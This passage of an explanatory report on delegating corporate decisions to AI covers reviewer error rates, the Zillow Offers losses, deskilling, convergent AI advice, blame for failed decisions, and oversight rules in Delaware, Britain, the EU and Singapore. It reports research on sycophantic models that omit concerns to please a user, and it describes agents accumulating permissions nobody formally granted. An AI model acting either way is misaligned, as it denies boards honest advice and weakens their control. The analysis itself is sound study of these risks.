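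The argument also applies to companies. The pump maker's board might refuse an agent that gets 5% of its prices wrong, but accept it if promised that a reviewer will check every change. In the opening example, the reviewer adds errors, so the promise would have reassured the board even though the results got worse.

Green doesn't want to hand the decisions to algorithms. He would require an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and to provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The agency could use the algorithm only after the public reviewed and approved the justification.

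In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) accept much of the diagnosis, acknowledging that overseers miss errors, add their own, and sometimes have responsibility without the power to prevent harm. They propose designing oversight deliberately and judging it by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They also divide oversight into layers, with one person correcting individual outputs, developers watching for trends over weeks, and compliance staff enforcing rules and contracts. At the pump maker, a reviewer might accept each of 200 slightly low prices, while an analyst notices from the monthly totals that a whole product line is underpriced.

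The framework includes worked examples but still needs trials to show that such oversight reduces harm. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from checklists to experiments. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm that a supervisor has had training and can stop the system, but only an experiment can measure what share of the system's errors she catches. Such experiments require people who know how to run user studies.

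Both sides want evidence that oversight works, and they disagree mainly about what to do when that evidence is missing. Green's position seems safer for a company that has not tested its reviewers. Such a company should decide whether to use the system as if nobody were checking individual decisions, and treat anything the reviewer catches as a bonus. Green defines oversight as human judgement at the moment of a particular decision, so his objection applies less to other parts of supervision, such as a spending limit that the payment software enforces without the supervisor's attention.

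### Which remedies have evidence behind them

A common proposal is for the supervisor to write down her own judgement before she sees the system's answer. This stops her from simply adopting the answer and gives the company a record of how often the two agree. All the managers in the food-waste experiment wrote a strategy before using AI, yet many still became more confident without improving it. Writing first therefore doesn't fully solve the problem, and the experiment can't show whether it helped, because no group skipped that step.

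The timing of AI help may also affect which options people consider. *More Ideas, Less Strategic Focus* compared AI help from the moment people framed a problem with help only at later stages, in a randomised trial with 305 MBA students. AI help increased the number of options, though the title suggests that focus suffered. Supervisors who make their own judgement before seeing the system's spend as long as they would without the system, which would defeat the purpose of delegating 1,000 price changes. For five bids a year, this takes little time and is worth doing even on thin evidence.

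Planting errors is a better-supported way to measure a supervisor. Shaw and Nave did this when they made their chatbot give wrong answers. The pump maker could add 50 wrong prices to the review queue and have software withdraw them before any customer sees them. If the reviewer finds 20, her true catch rate is probably between 28% and 54%. Measuring how often she overturns correct decisions takes far more cases. If she overturned 30 of 1,000 changes known to be correct, the true rate could be about 2% to 4%.

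Planting errors might also keep reviewers alert, which is one reason airport security services insert images of weapons into scans of real bags. The puzzle experiments didn't test that effect. The planted errors also have to resemble the system's real ones, or the company learns only how well its reviewer spots fakes. If an error is planted in a board paper, someone must reveal it before the directors vote.

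Adding another checker, human or artificial, can help or hurt depending on who may overturn a decision. The table shows the results of several arrangements for the 1,000 price changes. Each checker catches 40% of the errors and overturns 3% of the correct changes, and the two checkers make their mistakes independently.

| Arrangement | Errors corrected | Correct changes overturned | Errors left |
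|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| One checker reviews everything | 20 | 28.5 | 58.5 |
| Two checkers, and either can overturn | 32 | 56 | 74 |
| Two checkers, and both must agree | 8 | 1 | 43 |
| One checker reviews 100 flagged changes that contain 30 of the errors | 12 | 2 | 40 |

If either checker can overturn a change alone, the errors rise to 74, although the two together catch nearly two thirds of the original ones. If both must agree, the number falls to 43. These results depend on the checkers making their mistakes independently, and two models trained on similar text may well miss the same errors. The best direct evidence that a second checker helps comes from Yadav and Gurugubelli's contract experiment, in which the agents could consult the contract. In strategy, a second model often has nothing to check the first one's forecast against.

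The arrangement in the last row reduces errors the most, although the reviewer reads only a tenth of the changes, because 30% of the flagged changes are wrong. That is well above the 7% error rate at which her review starts to help. She would also have ten times as long for each change, which the calculation leaves out. The result depends on how accurately the software flags errors. If it picked the 100 changes at random, they would contain about five errors, and her review would again do slightly more harm than good.

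Singapore's financial regulator already encourages this kind of targeting by urging banks to apply controls in proportion to their risks, according to The Business Times. The experimental evidence is limited. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned some parts of a task to people and others to the AI in advance. The combination did 0.22 standard deviations better than the better of people or AI alone, but the uncertainty ranges from a loss of 0.42 to a gain of 0.87.

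A company also needs to measure whether interventions improve the outcome, because counting them can mislead. The reviewer in the opening example intervenes 48 or 49 times a week and looks conscientious, but nearly 60% of her interventions replace a correct price with a wrong one. To measure her effect on sales, the company could randomly ignore some of her corrections to low-risk prices and compare sales at the agent's prices with sales at hers. Nobody would have to decide which price was right. It would be irresponsible to run this kind of test on an acquisition or a drug trial.

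### Why strategy hides a supervisor's mistakes

The methods that work for prices need many decisions with quick, clear results, but strategic decisions are rare, and their results are slow and unclear. Suppose the head of acquisitions overrules the system five times a year and is right 60% of the time. To distinguish her reliably from someone tossing a coin, the company would need to know the outcome of nearly 200 overruled recommendations. At five a year, that would take almost 40 years, plus a few more for the last results to arrive. The company would have replaced the system many times by then, so most of the record would concern models it no longer used.

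If a supervisor blocks the purchase of a rival, the company never learns how the deal would have turned out. Another buyer may do well with the same rival, but that buyer has different products and managers, so its success may not show how the company would have done. If the company studies only the purchases that went ahead, it can find some of the errors the supervisor missed but none of the good deals she prevented.

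The company can get quicker feedback by breaking each decision into forecasts with dates. Before the purchase, the supervisor and the system could each estimate how many of the rival's customers will renew within a year, how many of its engineers will stay, and when the regulator will approve the deal. Ten forecasts for each of five deals would give 50 results a year. These would show whether she tends to correct the system's estimates in the right direction, though less reliably than 50 independent forecasts would. She could predict renewals well and still be wrong about whether the company should own the rival.

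Trials on invented cases let researchers compare strategies without waiting for real outcomes. The AEA RCT Registry (2025) lists an experiment in which participants write a short acquisition strategy, some with one of two kinds of AI help and others with only a search engine. Its planned end date is May 2026. Nobody carries out the acquisition, so the researchers have to score each strategy on how good it looks.

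## How delegation changes the organisation

A company can test a reviewer on a few thousand prices within weeks, but it takes much longer to learn how years of delegation change the company, including what its staff can still do, how much authority its systems now have, and whether its strategy still differs from its rivals'. One company learned about some of these effects by using an ordinary forecasting model, before LLM agents existed.

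### Zillow Offers

Zillow, an American property website, uses a statistical model to estimate what homes are worth. Its Zillow Offers business also used such forecasts to buy homes. When an owner who wanted a quick sale asked for an offer, Zillow forecast the resale price and offered cash. If the owner accepted, it bought the house, renovated it and put it back on the market. Each purchase was small for Zillow, but together they amounted to a bet of billions of dollars on house prices.

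A company that uses a model to price the houses it buys and resells can easily overpay even if its forecasts are right on average, because owners know about problems that the model misses, such as a damp cellar. Suppose half of the offers are 5% too high and half are 5% too low. If owners accept 80% of the high offers and 40% of the low ones, two thirds of the houses the company buys are overpriced, and it overpays by 1.7% on average. A rising acceptance rate is a sign that offers have become too generous, and the company can see it months before the first resale.

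Zillow's managers could and did depart from the forecasts. *What Went Wrong With Zillow?* (Parker and Putzier, 2021) cites people familiar with the matter who said the company tried to catch up with its rival Opendoor by offering well above what its algorithm and analysts considered market value. One anonymous employee in southern California told Inman (2021) that Zillow was buying 74% of the homes whose owners asked for an offer, while executives wanted 50% to 60%, and that "No one pumped the brakes." The 74% may not hold for the whole company. If these accounts are right, managers overrode the system to raise offers, but nobody overrode it to lower them when too many owners accepted. Zillow's announcement of the closure does not explain how freely an individual analyst could reduce an offer.

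The errors accumulated because Zillow could confirm that it had overpaid for a house only by reselling it. In the third quarter of 2021, it bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021), or more than three bought for every one sold. A shortage of renovation and resale capacity also slowed sales, which delayed this feedback just as purchases were speeding up. A rule limiting each quarter's purchases to one and a half times its resales would have allowed Zillow to buy only about 4,500 homes that quarter.

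In October Zillow stopped making new offers for the rest of the year and blamed a labour shortage, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021), but it was too late to avoid further losses. When Zillow announced the closure on 2 November, it held about 9,800 homes and had another 8,200 under contract, RISMedia (2021) reports. Zillow (2021) wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million for the third quarter. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth, mostly on homes it had not yet bought.

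The first write-down comes to about $31,000 for each home bought that quarter. Zillow was trying to sell about 7,000 homes for $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each, so it had overestimated their value by very roughly 8%. It also cut about a quarter of its staff, which is about 1,600 jobs if it had 6,400 employees, as Michigan Public reports, or 2,000 if it had 8,000, as The Philadelphia Inquirer reports.

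Zillow paid more for homes than it later expected to sell them for, but the accounts do not establish why. Rich Barton, the chief executive, blamed the unpredictability of house prices. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* also quotes the company as saying that reaching a profitable size would have taken too much capital. The division that included Zillow Offers had already lost $254 million before tax in the first nine months of 2020, so the forecasts of 2021 were not its only problem.

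Outsiders offered other explanations. Dave Meyer of the property website BiggerPockets told Parker and Putzier that buyers' preferences had shifted in a way that a machine-learning model can hardly account for. Bank of America examined more than 300 of Zillow's homes and suggested that Zillow might be buying speculatively, according to Fortune (2021). At the prices Zillow paid in Austin, its houses had gained 27% a year since their last sale, while homes in the city had gained an average of 6% a year over five years. The comparison probably exaggerates the overpayment, because Austin prices had risen unusually fast during the pandemic.

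If the model was at fault, Zillow needed better forecasts, and if managers outbid the model to grow faster, it needed a limit they could not lift. The case is good evidence that small purchases can add up to a large loss before the results are known, but weak evidence that the model caused the loss.

### Authority that grows in small steps

Executives at Zillow openly chose to let forecasts drive purchases, but a company can also give a system that much power without anyone deciding to. Suppose that in January the pump manufacturer lets its pricing agent change spare-part prices by up to 2%. In March the sales director lets it grant discounts, in May the marketing department lets it email customers, and in July the warehouse manager lets it order stock. Each permission is fairly harmless on its own, but by August the agent can cut the prices of a whole product line, announce the cuts and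 order enough parts to meet the demand. The company could then end up competing on price, a strategy its board never discussed.

As an AI agent gains permissions, the number of ways to combine them grows much faster than the number of permissions. Six permissions can combine in 57 ways, counting every group of two or more, and a manager who approves the sixth is unlikely to check them all. Limits can also rise gradually. If a supervisor raises a €10,000 spending limit by 10% a month because the agent has made no serious mistakes, the limit reaches nearly €100,000 after two years. The agent built its clean record mostly under lower limits, so that record is weak evidence of what it would do with the new one.

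The risk that delegated authority expands unnoticed is argued from theory. Delegation grew fast in Anthropic's research in 2026, but Anthropic was measuring that growth, so it is not an example of this risk. A direct test would compare what agents in many companies can do with what the boards believe they have approved.

The strongest argument for delegating in small steps is that it is the safest way to delegate. A company gives a new buyer a small budget and raises it as she proves herself. If it gave an AI agent full authority on the first day, the agent's first mistakes would be expensive. But agents, like managers, can gradually acquire powers that nobody formally gave them. A company can keep the benefit of small steps and limit this risk by listing all of an agent's permissions in one register and giving each an expiry date. Once a year, the board can ask whether it would grant the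 whole list to a new agent.

### Reviewers who never did the work

Suppose an analyst at the pump maker must build about 100 company valuations before she can judge other people's. At 20 a year, that takes five years. If a system builds nine out of ten, she builds only two a year and would need 50 years. The company may not notice the problem for a long time, because its current reviewers learned the work before it adopted the system. When those reviewers retire, the company will run short of competent replacements.

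The most direct evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres. The study covered 1,443 examinations that 19 experienced doctors did without AI, and compared those from the three months before the centres introduced the software with those from the three months after.

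Before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations, and afterwards in 22.4%. The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance. But the study was not randomised, and possible differences between the patients in the two periods, the season or some other change at the centres could explain part of the fall.

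A Norwegian trial had a different result. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Their rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones because they counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

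| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | not part of the comparison | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Norwegian doctors showed no significant loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues point out that their doctors had stopped using AI by the last phase, while the Polish doctors still used it in other examinations, so the loss may be temporary. The Norwegian trial can't settle this, because its results for experienced doctors are compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%. A supervisor who uses a system most days and occasionally has to work without it is in much the same position as the Polish doctors.

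The less experienced Norwegian doctors are a closer match for junior analysts. They found more polyps with the software, but when they later worked without it, their detection rate, adjusted for differences between patients, was about the same as at the start. There was no clear evidence that they had learned from using the software, but some of them did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest lasting improvement.

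For analysts, lawyers and managers, the evidence is much thinner. In the experiment by Kanis and colleagues, managers who used a chatbot remembered fewer of the points they had written themselves. But the experiment lasted a single session, and forgetting one analysis does not show that a manager has become less able to do the next. The claim that delegation will leave companies without competent strategic reviewers is therefore an inference from medicine, where doctors practise a visual skill and laboratories can soon confirm their findings. Valuing a company takes a different kind of judgement, and its loss could go unnoticed for years.

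Companies also don't need to preserve every skill, and the old apprenticeship had flaws. An analyst who spends her nights copying figures into a spreadsheet learns little about what a company is worth. She might learn faster by building her own valuation before comparing it with the system's. If she did this for half of the 20 deals a year, she would complete 100 valuations in ten years, and she might need fewer if the comparison taught her more than unaided practice. The pump maker can check each year whether this works by having its analysts value an old deal without the system.

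### When rivals get the same advice

Suppose five pump makers each have a 10% chance of choosing a strategy that ruins them. If they choose independently, the chance that all five fail is one in 100,000. If they all follow the same advice, it is one in ten. Each company's own risk is 10% in both cases, so none sees a reason to worry, but sharing the same advice leaves their customers and lenders much worse off. In practice the companies may suffer too, because five firms that choose the same market niche have to share it. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) cites theoretical work by Kleinberg and Raghavan in which relying on the same algorithm can benefit each user while making society worse off.

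Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that different models gave very similar answers to open-ended questions, an effect they call the "Artificial Hivemind". The Decoder reports an 82% overlap between two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3 and a version of Qwen. Wenger and Kenett, cited in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), found that LLMs' answers on creativity tests resembled one another far more than people's did. *IDEAFix* (2026) found that specific briefs made individual ideas more novel, but the models' ideas as a whole still clustered around digital technology.

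A study led by Esade Business School in Barcelona examined the business advice AI models give. Fortune (2026) reports that the models' answers tended to match current buzzwords rather than suit the situation, which the researchers call "trendslop". IBTimes UK's *CEOs Around the World Are Getting the Same Generic Advice From AI* reports that the researchers queried models from several developers tens of thousands of times and got near-identical recommendations, regardless of the industry or the amount of detail. This result is more worrying for strategy than those of the creativity tests, because adding context should have changed the advice.

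However, real companies ask AI their own questions, supply private data and can reject its answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) compared 61,565 finished submissions to 285 competitions between 2019 and mid-2026 on Kaggle, a website where programmers compete to solve the same data problem. After ChatGPT's release, the code became more alike in its wording, but the study found no such trend in the programmers' overall approach.

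The wording converged strongly even in trivial details such as the "seed", an arbitrary number that makes a program's random choices repeatable. Many programmers already used 42, a joke from a comic novel, and by May 2026 it appeared in 91.9% of submissions that set a seed. Burtch suggests that programmers choose the method themselves and leave such details to the AI, so the details converge while the methods stay varied. However, approaches were also slightly more similar in competitions with more AI-written code.

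If his explanation is right, a company's strategy will stay distinctive as long as its people decide which problem to solve and how. It is more likely to resemble its rivals' strategies if a model frames the problem, generates the options and ranks them. Kaggle contestants also have a strong reason to differ, because only the best entries win.

Theorists disagree about where heavy delegation leads. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* models an industry in which every firm's AI agent chooses from a huge catalogue of business models and learns only from those it has tried. Firms have good reasons not to copy one another, so each can settle into its own profitable niche. But an agent stops exploring once its predictions match its results, even if a better business model remains untried. Managers could add a new idea to the catalogue, but they have little incentive to while profits are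 high. The danger in this account is stagnation, and the tendency of some LLMs to favour an existing business could make it worse.

Uniformity can also reduce later innovation. *Improving Today, Narrowing Tomorrow* (2026) presents a model in which firms that adopt shared best practices do better at first but lose the differences that help their industry discover its next improvements. *Striking the Balance* proposes that a moderate focus on AI makes a firm's strategy more distinctive, while an excessive focus makes it less so.

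The closest evidence from real companies concerns pricing. *Beware the Agentic Convergence Trap* describes cases in hotels, grocery shops and housing where AI tools aligned competitors' prices or promotions without an agreement between the companies. These tools use similar market data and have similar goals, so their outputs may converge more readily than companies' decisions about what business to be in.

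Researchers have therefore measured how similar models' answers are, but the claims that companies will adopt similar strategies and fail together remain largely predictions from theory. Executives also resembled one another before they had chatbots, as many took the same business courses, hired the same consultancies and copied the same successful rivals. Fortune itself suggests that AI may only present an old problem in a new medium. To show that AI makes the problem worse, researchers would have to compare the strategies of similar firms with and without AI over several years.

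As a quick check, the pump maker can ask a model for a strategy using only public information about the company, then ask again with its private data. If the recommendation stays the same, rivals can probably get similar advice about their own businesses, and can guess what the pump maker will do.

### Support for a plan already chosen

Suppose the pump maker's chief executive has wanted for two years to buy the rival and asks a model to set out the strategic case. The model can help her win over the board without making a false statement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) lists ways a model can agree too readily with its user, which researchers call sycophancy. The model may leave out an awkward concern, match the user's certainty, or use balanced-sounding language that leads to the answer the user prefers. A director who checks the strategic case sentence by sentence will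 miss the concern that the model left out.

*Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026) tested how four models from late 2025 or earlier responded to flawed instructions from a manager, using 30 management scenarios. Some models challenged the false assumptions, while others tended to go along with them. A company can therefore reduce the problem by testing models before choosing one, for example with a plan it knows is bad.

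But a sycophantic model does not necessarily make its user more extreme. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make decisions in 30 kinds of task, such as dividing money between investments. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with an AI, and others decided without one. The AI gave 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it. Even so, people who talked to it moved away from their initial leanings, and the gap between those who had leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations.

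The conversation probably had a moderating effect because it also contained useful information. On tasks with a correct answer, people were somewhat more accurate after talking to the AI. When Conlon and Schwardmann made the model more sycophantic, the moderating effect weakened, but the AI still did not push people further apart than deciding alone did. Most of the 249 researchers they surveyed had predicted the opposite.

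Unlike the experiment's participants, who had only just formed a view and had no board to persuade, the chief executive has staked her reputation on the purchase and can choose which answers the board sees. If a model would support the purchase in 30% of independent attempts, asking it five times in different ways gives her an 83% chance of at least one favourable answer, even if the model has no tendency to agree with her. The board can protect itself by asking to see every answer and by having someone else write the question. That person should also request the best case against the purchase.

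Models may also make a growth plan look better than it is. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) found that LLMs forecasting share prices extended past trends too far and were too optimistic. *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) describes an experiment in which more than 300 managers and executives forecast Nvidia's share price. Those who consulted ChatGPT were more optimistic and less accurate than those who talked to their peers. The accuracy result depends heavily on how this one share happened to move, since a jump in its price would have made the optimists look accurate.

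These studies measured sycophancy and optimism directly, but only in small decisions or share forecasts. The claim that AI leads boards to approve bad acquisitions is an inference from those results. Executives could commission favourable reports long before LLMs existed, but a consultancy charges for a report and takes weeks to write it, whereas a model can produce ten versions in a morning.

### Executives without the system

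The strongest reply to most of these worries is to compare AI with unaided executives. People are prone to optimism, overconfidence and confirmation bias, the habit of reading new information as support for what they already believe. According to Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (2026), Green's findings show that LLMs have the same behavioural biases as people, including relying too much on past trends. If both make the same mistakes, removing the model will not prevent those mistakes. In the Kickstarter tournament, the best model also ranked the projects far better than the managers did.

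Companies run entirely by people also get stuck in existing practices. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* cites research by Repenning and Sterman on managers who invest too little in improving their processes because they see only the results of what they already do. If anonymous accounts are right, people at Zillow raised offers above both the model's and the analysts' valuations.

The comparison supports using AI, but not delegating in a way that removes a company's other checks. An analyst who spends three weeks on the rival's accounts may begin to doubt the purchase and tell the finance director, even if the chief executive asked only for the case in favour. An agent that does the same work in an hour will probably report doubts only if someone asks for them or the mandate requires it. The pump maker can use some of the time it saves to have an analyst who does not report to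 the chief executive argue against the purchase to the board.

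## Who answers for a delegated decision

A board may approve a purchase even after hearing the case against it, and the purchase may fail. Delegation is supposed to leave a person or body responsible for the decision, but in practice several people shape it, and afterwards each can truthfully point to something another of them decided.

### One failed purchase, four accounts

The pump manufacturer buys its rival for €80 million. Four months later the rival's largest customer, which brings in a fifth of its sales, leaves under a change-of-control clause that the review system never flagged. If the rival's value falls in proportion, the pump maker has lost about €16 million.

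| Who | What they decided | What they can say afterwards | What weakens the excuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | How the system searches for clauses | It found 95% of them, as advertised, and the buyer agreed to have a lawyer check | It may have known which clauses the system tends to miss |
| Supervisor | Which contracts to check by hand | The system never showed her this one | She could have read the largest customers' contracts anyway |
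| Chief executive | To use the system, with one reviewer and a two-week deadline | A qualified person signed off the review | She set the staffing and the deadline |
| Board | To buy, and at what price | Management presented a complete legal report | No director asked how the review worked |

All four statements are true. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a computer system's failure that it is hard to identify who is responsible.

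The supplier is unlikely to cover the loss. If the pump maker pays €200,000 a year for the system and the contract caps the supplier's liability at one year's fees, even a successful claim recovers little more than 1% of the €16 million. The company also can't easily avoid liability to outsiders by saying that its software acted alone. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the idea that the airline's chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger the chatbot had misinformed. The shareholders therefore bear most of the loss, while people inside the company argue over who is to blame.

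### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the people who operate automated systems can protect the technology in a similar way. When the whole system fails, the nearest person takes the blame, despite having had limited control over what it did.

One of her cases closely resembles human-on-the-loop oversight. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. Investigators then found that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that the automatic braking Volvo had built into the car did not work while Uber's software was driving. Prosecutors nevertheless decided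 against charging Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly to blame, since video showed her looking down before the crash, but the engineers who had left the car without automatic braking faced no charges.

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing, and part of the reactor core melted. Headlines blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in one crucial tank, and the reading the operators relied on was misleading. Managers had also put up with clogged filters for weeks.

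Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses while its screen indicated that it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the computer. Elish suggests this was because the technicians had no way of knowing about the fault, and because months of inquiries had already traced it to the manufacturer by the time the accidents became widely known.

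Elish chose these cases to illustrate an idea, so they can't show how often operators take unfair blame. She also writes about public perceptions rather than legal liability. The pattern may be weaker in companies, because executives are well known and shareholders can demand explanations from them. At Zillow, the chief executive explained the losses in public, though about a quarter of the staff lost their jobs. Green objects that oversight rules allow the same shift of blame, because an agency can blame whoever nominally checked the algorithm.

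### When it is fair to blame the supervisor

A supervisor deserves blame for an error only if she could reasonably have prevented it. This requires information about what the system is doing, time to act on it, the competence to recognise a mistake, and the authority to stop the system.

In the failed purchase, the supervisor had two weeks to check 10,000 contracts. At ten minutes each, she could read 480 in 80 working hours, so it would be unfair to blame her for not reading them all. But she could have read the 200 largest customers' contracts in about 33 hours, and the missing clause was in one of them. If she spent the time on random samples instead, she deserves some of the blame. If the chief executive had told her to look only at flagged contracts, the chief executive deserves most of it.

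Competence depends partly on recent practice. When ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly by hand. Two of the three had spent most of their flying hours in aircraft where pilots mainly monitor the automation. The crew had a little over four minutes before the plane hit the sea. A company makes a similar mistake if it has its head of acquisitions supervise a system for five years and then expects her to value a rival unaided in an afternoon.

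Authority also has to be usable. Leiva, the adviser quoted by TechTarget, says a named person must be able to press the "red button" without being penalised for it. A supervisor who loses her bonus when a deal misses its deadline has a strong reason not to stop the review, even if she has the right to.

### Directors' duties in Delaware and Britain

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware. National Law Review's *The Board Director's Playbook* explains that section 141(a) of the state's corporation law places a company's business under the direction of its board. Section 141(e) protects directors who rely in good faith on company records and on reports from the company's officers, employees and board committees. It also covers reports from another person, if the director reasonably believes the subject is within that person's professional or expert competence and if the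 company chose that person with reasonable care.

The protection has limits. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's Supreme Court found directors grossly negligent for approving the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting and a 20-minute oral presentation. The state later allowed companies to exempt directors from damages for carelessness in their charters, and many have. Directors who were careless but honest and loyal therefore seldom pay for a bad acquisition themselves.

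British directors have a duty to exercise independent judgement, which matters especially when a model ranks the options. According to Legal 500's *AI In The Boardroom* (2026), the Companies Act 2006 also requires them to promote the company's success and to use reasonable care, skill and diligence, and AI does not add to or change these duties. Directors may follow advice, but they must make up their own minds. A director who always votes for the model's first choice, without considering whether it is right, would find it hard to show that he had exercised independent judgement.

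After a single trader's losses brought down the bank Barings, English courts held that directors may delegate a task but must still supervise how others carry it out. The Act has no close equivalent of Delaware's section 141(e). A court would therefore ask whether the pump maker's directors reasonably trusted the legal report, including whether they should have asked which contracts a person had read.

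### When the adviser is a program

Section 141(e) protects directors who rely on a person, and its tests of expertise and careful selection apply to that person. If the company's chief lawyer presents a report that software helped to write, the directors rely on the lawyer and are probably protected. A director who asks a chatbot directly has no such person to rely on. National Law Review advises directors not to treat AI tools as independent experts, but the courts do not appear to have decided whether the section covers reliance on them.

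In a National Law Review hypothetical, a director named Sam uses a personal ChatGPT account to assess a confidential acquisition. The answer misses an important problem, and Sam repeats its reassuring conclusion at the meeting without saying where it came from. The other directors may take this for his own judgement, and they have no reason to check it as they would a machine's answer. Sam's silence therefore weakens their decision as well as his.

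It is also unclear what reasonable care would involve when a board chooses an AI adviser. A board can check a lawyer's qualifications and record, but a model may have no record of advising on acquisitions, and the supplier may replace it with a new version a month after the company tested it.

The legal standard might even rise until directors have to use AI. Jørgensen (2026), in *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance*, argues that stakeholders may expect more diligence from boards that can analyse far more information. If software can search 10,000 contracts in a day, a board whose lawyers read only 300 may come to look careless. Jørgensen works for Board Intelligence, which sells software to boards, so she has an interest in this prediction. Courts would also be setting a poor standard if they assumed that software finds every relevant clause in the contracts it searches.

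### The EU AI Act and its high-risk list

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight only for systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, the provider must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret, disregard or override its output, and stop the system safely.

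Article 26 applies to the deployer, the Act's term for the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, suspend its use if it may present a serious risk, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. These duties cover three of the four conditions for fair blame reasonably well. Neither article explicitly requires the deployer to give the overseer enough time, though "support" might include it.

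Corporate strategy and acquisitions are not on the high-risk list. The list's eight areas are biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as consumer credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices, can also be high-risk. A system that estimates the rival's value or reads its contracts would normally fall outside Articles 14 and 26. The Act also exempts systems built solely for scientific research, which probably covers much of drug discovery.

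The list can still affect a deal. If the pump maker later uses AI to decide which of the rival's employees to dismiss, that use falls under the list's employment category. The rival may also already have a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, and the pump maker would then take over the duties that come with it.

The high-risk duties had not yet taken effect in late 2026. According to Mondaq's *Every Company Needs An AI Use Policy*, the EU has deferred them until December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, a company can voluntarily apply the two articles to its strategic systems as a reasonable checklist. But a supervisor of the contract review can't rely on the Act to get her the training or authority she lacks.

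### Singapore's guidance for financial firms

In draft guidelines published in November 2025, Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), asked banks, insurers and other financial firms to assess each use of AI by its possible impact, its complexity and how far the firm relies on it. The EU instead starts from a list of uses. Under the MAS approach, a bank that used an agent to help choose an acquisition would have to consider the risk, even though the same use would probably fall outside the EU's oversight articles.

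MAS also has a framework for agents, called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime. In his letter to The Business Times, Pan describes it as more detailed guidance on how firms can authorise and record an agent's actions and escalate them to a person. An investigator would need these records to trace one payment among thousands. The guidance doesn't apply to a pump manufacturer, and it has less legal force than the EU Act because breaking MAS guidelines is not an offence in itself, although the regulator can count a breach against a firm when assessing it.

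### How boards use AI

Directors have adopted AI much faster than boards have written rules for it. OnBoard (2026), which sells software for board meetings, surveyed 531 people who work on or with boards. More than half of the directors who used AI had it summarise meeting papers, which can include acquisition plans and legal advice. ChatGPT was the most common tool.

| Survey | Directors using AI for board work | Policy on that use |
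|---|---|---|
| OnBoard | 92% in the previous six months | 37% of boards have at least basic guidelines, 6% enforce a policy |
| Diligent, cited by Mondaq | 82% | 6% of companies have one |

The two 6% figures measure different things, since OnBoard's leaves out boards with a written policy that nobody enforces. OnBoard also found that 88% of respondents whose boards enforce a policy rated those boards as effective, compared with 55% of those whose boards have no policy. The first group included only about 32 people, and they were judging their own boards. OnBoard acknowledges that such boards tend to be larger and better resourced, so the policy may have had little to do with the higher ratings.

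*Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) reports a Board Intelligence survey of more than 400 directors and executives, in which 49% of directors said their board was actively reviewing which decisions should stay with people. Board Intelligence (2026) also puts the share of boards debating the question at 84%, though this may include boards that have only talked about it.

Lloyds, a British bank, uses an AI agent to help plan and analyse matters before meetings, and at one company a director has AI argue against every proposed deal. A few boards have gone further. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund gave an AI system called SKAI a seat and a vote in 2025. The country's financial regulator considers the appointment unlawful, and SKAI remains only as a pilot. Delaware law requires every director to be a natural person. As Joanne McEnteggart of the fund-services firm IQ-EQ told Birchall, the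 law can't hold a bot personally responsible, so each vote given to one leaves fewer people to answer for the result.

### Deloitte Australia's partial refund

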